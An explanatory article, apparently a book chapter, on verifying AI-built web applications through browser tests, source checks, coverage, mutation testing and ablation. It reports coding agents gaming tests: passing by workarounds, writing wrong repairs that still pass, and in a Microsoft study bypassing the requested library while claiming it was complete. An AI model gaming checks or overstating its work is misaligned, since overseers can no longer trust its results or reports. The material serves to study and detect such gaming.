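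Screenshot tests can catch these faults by comparing a picture of the page with a stored one. Playwright's *SnapshotAssertions* describes settings for how many pixels may differ. But the stored picture usually comes from the program being tested, so if the terms were already invisible when somebody approved it, the comparison will keep passing.

A visual regression test can also fail when nothing is wrong. Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing* lists graphics hardware, operating system, fonts and browser version among the things that change how a page looks, and recommends a tightly controlled environment. For the booking page, it makes sense to keep the setting at 24 for the screenshot and use random numbers only in the text test. Mhangami suggests attaching screenshots to each proposed change so that a reviewer sees the page as well as the code. A clinic manager could review those screenshots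 too.

### Browser tests of AI-generated applications

A person who writes browser tests before a coding agent builds the application does not know what the buttons will be called or how many screens there will be. TDDev, a system for building web applications described in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by using an AI model as the tester. First, a model turns the request into tests, which the user can correct. Each test has a feature, a list of actions and an outcome that should appear on the page. After the coding agent has built the application, a testing agent opens it in a browser. At each step, the testing agent reads a structured list of the text and controls on the page, then either writes the next Playwright command or gives a verdict. If the test fails, TDDev sends the coding agent a report of what the testing agent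 did and saw, for example that a login form had fields for an email address and a password but no submit button.

Liang and colleagues tried this on 20 applications from a public collection. They compared giving the agent feedback after each feature, after it had built the whole project, and whenever it chose to run the tests. The table gives the average score of the finished applications on checks written by people, with half a point for a partial pass.

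| Coding model | Testing model | No browser feedback | After each feature | After the whole project | When the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

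The agents without browser feedback also had the checks in writing, so the gains probably come from learning how the page failed. But the feedback loop used the scoring checks in another format. The results show that browser feedback helps agents meet known requirements, but not how the applications behave outside them. A hard-coded sentence could also raise the score as much as a working feature.

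TDDev can also write the tests itself. Across all 101 applications in the collection, its tests covered 575 of the 647 checks that people had written, or 88.9 percent. Many of the checks they missed involved details that the request did not state, such as confirmation messages and whether changes were saved.

To measure the tester's reliability, Liang and colleagues built ten tiny applications, each in a working and a broken version, and ran two tests on every version. The tester failed the broken versions in all 20 evaluations, but it also failed the working versions in 5 of 20. In one case, a calculator's button showed "+", but the tester searched for the word "Add". In another, a registration form's confirmation was worded slightly differently from the one in the test.

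Liang and colleagues call such false alarms "conservative but safe" because they only trigger unnecessary repairs. Their own results suggest that false alarms can do considerable harm. With Qwen3.5 as the tester, 56 percent of test runs ended in failure and the system gave up on 49 percent of the features. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 testing the same coding model's work, the figures were 21 and 12 percent. A false alarm also puts an agent in the same position as the agents in ImpossibleBench, which could pass only by using a workaround.

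One way to reduce such errors is to let the model choose what to measure but not interpret the results. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) did this for coding agents that had failed a browser test. A model writes a script that clicks through the live page and records facts such as an element's text or layout setting, and the coding agent receives the raw values. With this feedback, MiniMax M2.7 repaired 57.6 percent of the failed tasks it retried, compared with 45.1 percent when it had only the test's error messages. Feedback from human testers led to a similar repair rate of 54.5 percent.

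In an earlier version, a second model interpreted the measurements. On a calculator project, it reported a page title, "Blog", and server errors that did not exist. The number of tasks passed at the first attempt fell from 11 to 4 out of 20. Even accurate feedback may not help a stronger agent. GLM-5 completed 44.5 percent of all tasks within two attempts on its own, but 37.7 percent with measurements from GPT-5.4's scripts.

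### Finding bugs without a list of requirements

TDDev's tester has a list of what to check. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, studied whether a model can find bugs without one. They had Claude Code build 102 applications from long, demanding requests. They then used people and AI models to search for bugs over several rounds, and confirmed 190 bugs in 77 percent of the applications. Each model tested received a description of the application and a browser it could control by writing Playwright code.

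The main score is the average share of known bugs that a model found in each application. If an application has no known bugs, the model gets full marks for reporting none and zero otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 42.6 out of 100. It correctly judged whether an application had bugs in 83 percent of cases, but a tester that said every application had bugs would have been right in 77 percent. Newer models may do much better, since GPT-5.5 scored 39.4 and its predecessor GPT-5.4 only 17.6.

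Hong and colleagues also gave Opus 4.7 the same task with different tools. The last column shows the average share of its reports that matched a known bug.

| What the tester could do | Bugs found (score) | Reports that matched a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Write code that controls the browser | 42.6 | 38.3% |
| Use only a mouse and keyboard | 32.9 | 27.8% |
| Read the source code without running it | 35.9 | 10.6% |

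Reading the code found more of the known bugs than using a mouse and keyboard did, but about nine in ten reports from reading the code did not match a known bug. Some of these may be real bugs missing from the list, but the difference between the two methods still suggests that trying a suspected fault in the browser removes many false reports.

Many games are especially hard to check because they draw everything on a single canvas, an area of the page that holds only a picture. Searching the canvas for text or buttons finds nothing, even when the player can read the score. In one space shooter, a powerful enemy appears after two minutes of play, and it is hard for an agent to survive that long. GPT-5.5 downloaded the game's source, added a few lines that gave it access to the internal values, and reloaded the game. It then set the timer to 119.95 seconds, and the enemy appeared within a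 third of a second. It used the same method to discover that the enemy's bullets stayed in play after the game moved on to the next round.

This applies half of the rule about causes and results. The agent changed the cause directly and could see the enemy on the screen, so the test confirms that the enemy appears when the timer reaches two minutes. It does not confirm that the timer runs correctly in ordinary play. The code added to the game also makes the tested program slightly different from the one players use.

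The failed attempts show that a screenshot helps only if the model interprets it correctly. On one page, each cell of a countdown showed two overlapping digits instead of one. Opus 4.7 had the screenshot and had counted twice as many digits as there should have been, but it decided that it had caught them mid-animation and passed the page. In a gardening shop with no known bugs, a model objected that the stock count did not fall after a sale, although the shop's description didn't say that it should.

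### What source checks can find

Some requirements concern the source code itself. If the clinic forbids a package that sends patient data to an advertising company, a page with the package may look exactly like one without it. A test can read the program's list of packages:

```python
def test_no_banned_package():
    packages = open("requirements.txt").read()
    assert "ad-tracker" not in packages
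```

The test takes little effort and catches the usual way of adding a package, though an agent could get around it by copying the package's code into the project under another name.

Source checks can also cover paths that no test runs. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for people who cannot read code. It finds missing connections between what a user does and what should happen next. In the paper's example, a customer enters a valid discount code in a shop and the page displays "Discount applied!", but the program neither shows nor saves the lower total.

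The user states the expected connection by clicking on the running page, choosing the Apply button as the action and the total as the thing that should change. FlowCheck writes this as a constraint:

```text
P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1
```

It means whenever the user presses the Apply button (`A`), the program must write (`w`) a new total based on what it reads (`r`) from the discount field. The 1 means "always", and a 0 would mean "never". FlowCheck then searches the code with CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a database of its parts and the connections between them. Here, FlowCheck checks whether the button's code can reach the total, whether every path through that code writes the total, and whether the new value comes from the discount field. In the faulty shop, the code writes only the message, so the constraint fails.

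In a preliminary study, Vir and colleagues had three AI systems build four applications each and found 23 distinct failures. In several image galleries, for example, the user's favourites changed to different pictures after a reload, because the program had saved the pictures' positions instead of the pictures themselves. FlowCheck's constraints could fully express 11 of the 23 failures.

The main test used four other applications, modelled on well-known sites such as Amazon and Airbnb. An agent introduced 30 faults that broke known constraints, and FlowCheck found all 30 without a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.7 found 26 when it read the same code with a list of the features and a checklist of unusual cases, and the other models found fewer. The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had the exact rules that the faults broke. The test shows that the constraints work as intended on simple code,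 but not that users would think of the right constraints.

Source checks can find faults that a browser test can miss. In the Airbnb-style application, the booking code updated the total only for groups of up to four guests. A browser test that booked for two people would have passed. FlowCheck found the fault because it examined every path through the code, including the path for five guests.

The method has clear limits. It cannot fully check pages that a script builds in the browser, as the popular frameworks React and Vue do. It also checks where a value comes from and not what the program does with it. On the booking page, this line would satisfy a constraint that the displayed limit must come from the setting:

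```python
limit = 24 + 0 * free_hours
```

The calculation uses the setting, but the result is always 24. A browser test with a random setting would expose this. The source check can find a missing connection that the browser test never reaches, so the two work well together.

### Wording and hard-to-reach screens

Even a well-designed browser test can be too strict or too loose about wording. If it requires an exact sentence, it rejects harmless rewording. The test above accepts any text containing "24 hours before", so it would also accept "Cancellation is never free, not even 24 hours before your appointment". It would accept "124 hours before" too, because that contains "24 hours before".

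A compromise is to check the number strictly but allow the wording around it to vary. The specification can require a test id on the number, and the test can check that the element contains exactly "24". Somebody still has to confirm that the surrounding sentence means what the clinic intends. A person can do this once for each new wording, and a reviewer model that operates the page could do it more often.

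A test that accepts loose matches can miss a large loss of content. Yoshimi and colleagues also worked on a search assistant for 336 scientific programs. Their evaluation counted a question about using a program as answered if the assistant retrieved any passage about the right program. A cleaning step had removed all 22 installation pages for one program, but the evaluation did not detect this because a general introduction remained. The team found out only when a user asked how to install the program.

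Other faults appear only on screens that are hard to reach. The booking page should show a different message to patients who book 15 hours before an appointment, and a test that always books for next week will never trigger it. The test can set the program's clock to 15 hours before a free appointment and open the page as a patient. It can also repeat the visibility check in a phone-sized window, where the terms may be hidden behind a menu.

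Preparing such situations becomes harder as the application grows. An audience member asked Mhangami how to test complex applications that first need to be in a particular state. Mhangami suggested using specialized testing agents and testing the program's interfaces directly, but did not demonstrate either.

Some faults also depend on timing or unusual movement. In one of the games that Hong and colleagues tested, pausing during the countdown between rounds left the pause message stuck on the screen. In a diagram editor, a box kept following the pointer if the user dragged it out of the drawing area and released the mouse button over the side panel. Opus 4.7 ran 32 scripts on the editor but made only four real drags, all inside the drawing area, and missed the fault.

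## Why coverage is not enough, and how deliberate errors test the tests

A test cannot find a fault in code that it never runs, so programmers measure **coverage**, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. But a test can run every line of a program and still pass when the program is wrong, so high coverage does not guarantee good tests, although many teams treat it as a sign of them.

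### Full coverage from tests that cannot fail

Suppose the clinic charges 40 dollars for a late cancellation, or the price of the appointment if that is lower:

```python
def late_fee(price):
    fee = 40
    if price < 40:
        fee = price
    return fee
```

**Line coverage** is the share of lines that run. The call `late_fee(30)` runs every line of this function, so its line coverage is 100 percent. **Branch coverage** is the share of possible outcomes that occur at the points where the program makes a decision. The `if` has two outcomes, and `late_fee(30)` produces only one of them. Adding the call `late_fee(100)` produces the other and raises branch coverage from 50 to 100 percent. This test makes both calls:

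```python
def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(30)
    late_fee(100)
```

Coverage is now complete, but the test has no assertion, so it would pass whatever the fee was and fail only if the code crashed.

Other tests have an assertion about the wrong thing. A **mock** is a stand-in for part of a program that returns whatever the test writer tells it to return. Mocks have good uses, such as replacing the payment company so that a test does not charge a real card. Here, however, the mock replaces the function that the test is supposed to check:

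```python
def test_fee_is_capped():
    late_fee = Mock(return_value=40)
    assert late_fee(100) == 40
```

The assertion compares 40 with 40, and the clinic's own function never runs.

An expected value copied from the program's output is harder to spot. Suppose the agent typed `price > 40` by mistake, so that a patient with a 100-dollar appointment pays 100 dollars. The agent then records that result as the expected value:

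```python
def test_fee_for_long_appointment():
    assert late_fee(100) == 100
```

Correcting the mistake would make this test fail.

### Assertions in tests written by agents

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) measured how often agents' tests contain a meaningful check. The study covered 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject) that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. These pull requests changed 86,156 test files.

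A script searched the lines the agents added to each file. It rated the file's checks as strong if they compared a result with an expected value, or checked its type, contents or an error. It rated them as weak if there were no assertions, or if the assertions only checked that a result existed, that something was true or false, that the program had called a mock, or that the output matched a stored copy. By this measure, 80.2 percent of the changes had weak checks or none.

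That figure probably overstates the problem. If an agent renames a function in an existing test file, the added lines may contain no assertion even though the file has dozens. New files are a better measure because the script reads all of their contents. The share of new files with strong checks ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. Codex also submitted 65 percent of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects one agent. Agents have also changed a great deal since July 2025.

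The script can also misclassify individual tests. It counts `assert is_leap_year(2028)` as weak because the assertion compares no values, even though it is a complete check for that year. It counts the test that expects a 100-dollar fee as strong, although the expected value is wrong. Banik and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models often wrote assertions that matched what the program did instead of what it should do. Files whose only checks involved mocks or stored copies made up less than 1 percent of the total.

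Projects merged 72.6 percent of the pull requests that had only weak checks, compared with 59.7 percent of those with the strongest. But the pull requests with the strongest checks were much larger, and after adjusting for size and other differences, Banik and colleagues found that the strongest checks were associated with 28 percent higher odds of acceptance.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

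Researchers disagreed about the value of coverage long before coding agents existed. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They introduced small errors into the programs and counted how many each suite caught.

Suites with higher coverage generally caught more errors, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, coverage was much more weakly correlated with the number of errors caught. A correlation of 1 means two quantities always rise together, and 0 means they are unrelated. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

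Holmes and other researchers later criticized this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They point out that developers don't aim for a fixed number of tests. Developers add tests to cover untested code, which makes the suite grow, so holding its size constant removes part of the benefit of seeking coverage.

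The correlation between coverage and fault detection can also understate how useful coverage is. One real fault was detected by only 23 of 6,068 available tests, but a random tenth of the tests included at least one of those 23 about 91 percent of the time. Because almost every suite detected the fault, the correlation could not have been higher than 0.56, however useful coverage was.

Chen and colleagues then simulated how people choose tests, using 231 real faults. Tests chosen because they increased coverage found more faults than the same number of tests chosen at random. Once coverage could not increase further, choosing tests that caught additional deliberate errors worked better than continuing to choose by coverage. The best strategy was to choose tests by coverage first and then by the deliberate errors they caught.

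So it makes sense to look at coverage first, because it is easy to measure and shows which code has no tests. But both studies used tests that developers had written for their own projects. An agent told to reach 90 percent coverage can do so with tests like the one with no assertion, and then coverage doesn't indicate how many faults the tests would find.

### Mutation testing

**Mutation testing** means making small deliberate errors in a program and counting how many of them the tests notice. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, a study from Google and two universities, describe it as a promising alternative to coverage because the results suggest specific tests to add. The procedure is simple enough for a short script:

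1. Run the tests on the unchanged program and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make one small change, such as replacing `<` with `>`. Programmers call the changed program a mutant.
3. Run the tests again. If at least one fails, they have caught the error.
4. Undo the change and repeat the process with the next one.

Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them. The mutation score leaves these out:

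```text
score = errors caught / (errors made - harmless changes)
```

Suppose the clinic's test now has two assertions, `late_fee(30) == 30` and `late_fee(100) == 40`. The table shows five changes to the function.

| Original | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fee = 40` | `fee = 41` | Caught, because a 100-dollar appointment now costs 41 |
| `price < 40` | `price > 40` | Caught, because a 30-dollar appointment now costs 40 |
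| `fee = price` | `fee = 0` | Caught, because a 30-dollar appointment now costs nothing |
| `price < 40` | `price < 39` | Missed |
| `price < 40` | `price <= 40` | Harmless, because the fee for a 40-dollar appointment is 40 either way |

The score is 3 / (5 − 1), or 75 percent. With the missed error, a patient with a 39-dollar appointment would pay 40 dollars. Adding the assertion `late_fee(39) == 39` catches this error and raises the score to 100 percent. The test without assertions has the same coverage but scores zero.

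In *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, Harry Floyd made 105 deliberate errors, one at a time, in an 822-line module, a file of code that other programs can use. The module's 21 tests all passed on the original code, and they caught 38 of the errors, or 36 percent.

Of the 67 missed errors, 49 were in code that no test ran, so a coverage report would have shown the gap. The other 18 were on lines that the tests did run. Many of these were in a function that counts items from the past week. Its only test checked that the count was not negative. One deliberate error made the function look a week into the future, where there was nothing to count, so it returned zero and the test passed. Floyd asked a coding agent to write a better test, and the new one adds one recent item and requires a count of exactly one.

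A list of missed errors gives an agent a clear task. In a smaller example, Floyd gave Claude Code nine missed errors, and it wrote four tests that caught all of them. But a new session, asked only to add tests, also got a perfect score. The function was four lines long and came with a clear description, so the list probably matters more for code that is harder to understand.

A person still has to check the expected values, because tests that record a wrong program's output can also get a perfect mutation score.

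### Testing against a version with a known bug

A project's history contains real mistakes, which can be more revealing than errors made by a tool. A test writer can remove the fix for a past bug and run the same tests on the code with and without it.

| Fixed version | Version with the bug | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The test detects the bug |
| Pass | Pass | The test misses the bug or checks something unrelated |
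| Fail | Pass | The test may treat the bug as correct behaviour |
| Fail | Fail | The test is broken or has found another bug |

*Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026) reports an evaluation of this kind, which the publishers of TestManagement.com ran on their own product. They wanted to know whether an agent writes better tests from a detailed description of each test than from a one-line statement of what should be true. After reviewing more than 200 fixed bugs, they chose two that they could restore cleanly and that left the product looking healthy. The agent wrote tests from either detailed or one-line instructions, with or without access to the source code.

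One bug made a failed command report success to other programs, although the message on the screen was right. All four test suites caught it. The other bug broke two requirements. The suite written by the agent with one-line instructions and access to the code caught both failures, and the other three suites caught neither. For one of these requirements, one suite had 20 tests and another had five. Both looked professional and passed on the fixed version, but only one detected the bug.

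For one of the two broken requirements, the agent's detailed instructions were to check a machine-readable version of the output. The bug affected only the version for people, so the tests missed it. For the other requirement, the instructions led the agent to a different bug that was present in both versions. Tests written from detailed instructions found two such bugs, which the publishers had not known about.

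The evaluation covered two requirements, one product and one model, with one run per condition, so it cannot show which kind of instruction is better in general. The publishers had expected the detailed instructions to do better, but reported that they did not. The more useful finding is that nobody could have identified the better tests by looking at them or by running them only on the working product.

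The method is easiest to use when fixing a bug, because the old version is still available. The new test should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. The bug has to be what causes the failure, since a missing file or a timeout can also make a test fail. A similar check works for new features. If a test of the cancellation terms passes before the agent has built them, it probably doesn't check anything the feature adds.

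### Writing a workaround on purpose

The clinic's three assertions about prices of 30, 39 and 100 dollars have a perfect mutation score for the five changes in the table. This function passes all three:

```python
def late_fee(price):
    return {30: 30, 39: 39}.get(price, 40)
```

It looks for the price in a list of two and returns 40 for everything else, so a patient with a 20-dollar appointment pays 40. No single small change to the real function would produce it. Test writers can look for this weakness by writing the workaround themselves and confirming that at least one test fails. Here none does, so the test needs more prices:

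```python
for price in range(1, 40):
    assert late_fee(price) == price
```

This checks every whole-dollar price from 1 to 39, so comparing the price with 40 is now less work than listing the answers.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models try to write incorrect repairs that still passed the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A repair counted as incorrect if it behaved differently from the developers' repair on at least one input. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8 percent. A failed attempt may therefore reflect the model's ability as much as the quality of the tests.

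The stricter figure for Sonnet 5.5, which counts only differences on inputs that the original request mentioned, is 21.8 percent. Both figures depend on help that an ordinary coding agent would not have, because the models could see part of the correct repair and had instructions to avoid it. Without that help, 31 percent of Sonnet 5.5's supposedly wrong repairs that passed the tests were the correct repair. Anyone who uses this method needs to confirm that a repair is wrong before blaming the tests for accepting it.

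New tests also need checking, to confirm that they reject the workaround and accept the correct program. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong repairs, 61.9 percent of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct repair. Some tried to load code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. In one run without this check, a reviewer model concluded that the new tests had closed the gap in seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed this for only one.

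Deliberate attempts to get around a test can expose different weaknesses than small errors in the results it checks. In 40 scientific tasks, Rajan damaged correct results in known ways, for example by multiplying all the numbers by a constant. The automated checks for five tasks accepted some of the damaged results, although none of the AI attackers had found a way to pass those five with a wrong answer.

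### How many accepted repairs were wrong

The effect of weak tests is easiest to measure when there is a correct program to compare against. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 repairs that three AI tools had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they made the original repair. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the 877 repairs (7.8 percent) failed. These repairs had broken something else in the program.

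Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that the full set of tests missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the AI tool's repair and the developers' repair, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards unreliable tests. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 percent of the repairs.

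A request often allows several behaviours, so a difference is not always a mistake. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these repairs by hand and judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often a sign that the request was vague. From these results, they estimate that about 11 percent of all accepted repairs were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by a little over six percentage points.

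One of the wrong repairs was in SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy rejected ordinary points on a plane, wrongly reporting that their coordinates were imaginary numbers. The AI tool changed the code to skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points worked again, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates too. None of the existing tests used an imaginary coordinate with the setting off, and PatchDiff generated one that did.

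Later projects added tests to the benchmark itself. *UTBoost* (2025) generated more tests for both SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first added tests for code that the existing ones did not reach. It then had a model write plausible but wrong repairs, and added further tests to reject them.

| Added check | Task set | Repairs that had passed | Repairs rejected |
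|---|---|---|---|
| All developer tests (Wang and colleagues) | Verified | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| *UTBoost* | Lite | 599 | 170 (28.4%) |
| *UTBoost* | Verified | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The studies tested different agents and repairs, so the percentages do not form a trend. In *SWE-ABS*, the top agent's success rate fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

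Some of the rejected repairs may be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests that depended on details of the developers' repair. They revised or removed those tests before counting the rejected repairs, but tests can still reject correct programs whenever a test writer treats one correct program as the only possible one.

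*SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs each test suite on several correct repairs and several wrong ones. According to Rajan, only 9.21 percent of the suites written by language models accepted the correct repairs and rejected the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks hard by removing those whose bugs models could easily reproduce in a test.

### What deliberate errors miss

Mutation testing can only change code that exists. If the agent never wrote anything to handle the night when the clocks change, there is no line to alter, and the tests can catch every deliberate error while patients still pay the wrong fee. Running a new test on the version from before the feature existed and disabling a whole component both help, but they depend on somebody having thought of the requirement.

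A similar gap arises when a change in one place requires a change in another. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a repair to Django, a tool for building websites, that changed how the program writes certain special characters. The function that turns web addresses into links had to change too. The developers' test checked only the characters, so a repair that left the link function unchanged still passed.

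Harmless changes cause a different problem, because no test can catch them. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the count equals 10. Making it stop when the count is 10 or more changes nothing, because the count always reaches exactly 10. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that no automatic method can identify every harmless change in every program, so someone has to inspect the missed changes or accept an imprecise score. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that a change was harmless if none of the developers' tests caught it. They counted between 0.4 and 35 percent of the changes as harmless, depending on the program, and these probably included some real errors that the tests missed.

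That uncertainty makes a perfect score a poor target for an agent. It could waste time on changes that no test can catch, or write tests that detect particular changes without usefully checking what the program should do. Floyd recommends working through the list of missed errors and ignoring the percentage. Some errors may not be worth catching. In Floyd's module, one error mattered only if a file's timestamp exactly matched the cutoff, and Floyd left it uncaught with a comment explaining why.

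### Reducing the cost

In its simplest form, mutation testing runs the whole test suite once for every error. The tool that Inozemtseva and Holmes used made 30,779 changes to one program, a compiler with about 724,000 lines of code. If its tests took one minute, testing every change would take about 21 days. A larger program has more places for errors and usually more tests, and the total time is the number of errors multiplied by the time each test run takes. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Fraser, Ivanković and Just, 2021), a paper on Google's experience, says that people long considered the technique impractical because there are so many possible errors.

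Google reduces the number of deliberate errors by changing only lines a programmer has just edited. It also checks coverage first, which fits the strategy that worked best in Chen and colleagues' simulation. According to Floyd, Google's engineers act on errors the tests missed when these appear during code review, but ignore the same errors in a long separate report.

Another way to save time is to generate errors that are more often useful. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compares errors written by language models with those from mutmut, a tool that applies fixed rules. On one collection of short programming puzzles, mutmut took 2.4 seconds per error, but only about one error in 22 was useful, so each useful error took 54 seconds. The language models took 7 to 12 times as long per error, but less time per useful error. The comparison covers small functions, and using the models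 also costs money for the text they process.

Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) describes using language models to write fewer errors that are more relevant to a particular concern. In a trial on Meta's own products from October to December 2024, the system made thousands of privacy-related errors and wrote hundreds of tests to catch them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta's privacy engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

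Security companies are adapting the technique for coding agents. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) introduces two tools, mewt and MuTON, because older ones were slow and tied to one programming language. mewt works with several languages, and MuTON adds support for the TON blockchain's languages. The company also provides instructions that help an agent choose efficient settings.

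Meta has since moved towards tests that it does not keep. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each proposed code change, and reports that it has prevented serious failures from reaching users. Nobody has to update the discarded tests, and Meta (2026) says that people need to review a test only when it catches a bug. Deciding what counts as a bug is difficult. If the clinic raises its late fee to 50 dollars, a test based on the old program will fail even though the new fee is correct. To tell this apart from a mistake, the system needs some evidence of what the clinic wanted.

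## Checking that the requested component does the work

A browser test can show that a program behaves correctly, but not which part produced the behaviour, which matters when the request was for a particular part. Suppose a clinic asks for a fee calculator that its website and its reception desk can both use. If the website works out the fee itself, patients pay the right amount, but the test doesn't show whether the calculator works. **Ablation** disables a whole component, rather than introducing small errors as mutation testing does, to see whether the tests depended on it.

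### An experiment with a table library

*Building to the Test*, a study by Yanuo Ma, Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Ben Schultz of Microsoft, tested whether agents deliver the component they were asked for. Microsoft products such as Teams use a table built with React that lets users sort and select rows and resize columns. The agents had to rebuild it for Angular, a competing framework, as a library of parts that programmers can use in their own applications. The instructions called for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out demos that did everything in one piece.

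A library has no screen of its own, so a browser test needs a demonstration page that uses it. The study's 222 Playwright tests run on such a page. The original table passes all of them, so no test conflicts with the request.

The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot CLI, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

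- **No access:** the agent never saw the tests and had to check its work against the original table.
- **Access with a warning:** the agent could run the tests at any time and see their names and results, but not their code. Its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Access without the warning:** the instructions told the agent to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

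| Condition | Model | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs where the page bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | Not measurable |
| No access | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | Not measurable |
| Access with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Access with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
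| Access without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without access, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. Their own tests checked individual functions and missed many faults that appear only when somebody uses the table. One agent considered a fuller test in a browser but decided against it, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

With access to the tests, all but one run scored 221 or 222. The exception was an agent that opened the tests' help page but never ran them. In seven of the twelve runs, however, the demonstration page did at least some of the tested work. One agent scored 221 even though it put the entire table into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

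Even the agents that used their libraries properly left out work that the tests did not check. All three Claude runs without access included the file needed to publish an Angular library, but none of the six runs with access did.

### How the audit and the ablation worked

The researchers audited four features: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. For each one, they followed three steps:

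1. Find the library's code for the feature and check whether it keeps track of what matters, such as which rows the user has selected.
2. Find the demonstration page that the tests operate.
3. Count the places where the page uses the library's code for that feature.

A feature counted as *used* if the page called the library's code. It counted as *unused* if the library had a working version but the page relied on its own copy. It counted as *absent* if the library had no code for the feature, or only drew it on the screen. For example, one library displayed a handle for resizing columns, but the page had to calculate the new width. Across the twelve runs with access, 28 features were used, 12 unused and 8 absent. An unused feature is harder to notice than an absent one because the library looks complete.

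To confirm these verdicts, the researchers replaced the body of a library function with code that did nothing, keeping its name and inputs so the program would still run. They then reran that feature's tests.

Two of the runs had scored 222 overall and passed all 29 resizing tests. In the GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, because the page had its own resizing code. In the Claude run, disabling the library's code made 12 tests fail. The other 17 presumably check things that don't depend on the new width, such as whether the handle appears.

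Disabling any of the 12 unused features had no effect on the related tests. The researchers also disabled three used features as controls, and between 7 and 15 tests failed each time. The other 25 "used" verdicts are based only on call counts. One call was enough for that verdict, so the audit may have missed pages that used the library for some of the work and duplicated the rest.

### What the experiment can support

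The study covers one task and two versions of one product. The researchers argue that a small, tightly controlled experiment can show that a problem exists, and they leave open how common it is. That is reasonable, but it means seven in twelve is not an estimate of how often coding agents do this.

Another objection is that the two conditions with access differed in several instructions, not just the warning. The researchers say they made these changes deliberately and base no claim on comparing those two conditions. Their main comparison is between access and no access.

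That comparison also has problems. Agents with access also received the original table's demonstration pages, which may have encouraged them to concentrate on building pages. The agents without access delivered no page that the tests could operate, so the researchers wrote one for each of the six libraries. They wrote those pages to call the libraries, so the audit could not find an unused feature. It even counted keyboard navigation as used in a library that had no code for it. The experiment shows that agents with access often bypassed their own libraries, but not whether they would have done so if they had built a page without seeing the tests.

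The researchers also consider whether the agents showed poor judgment or knowingly avoided the work. One agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the testing software). This suggests it knew it was doing less than the request required. But several agents ended by describing a complete library they had not delivered, and the researchers take this as a sign that those agents may not have noticed the gap.

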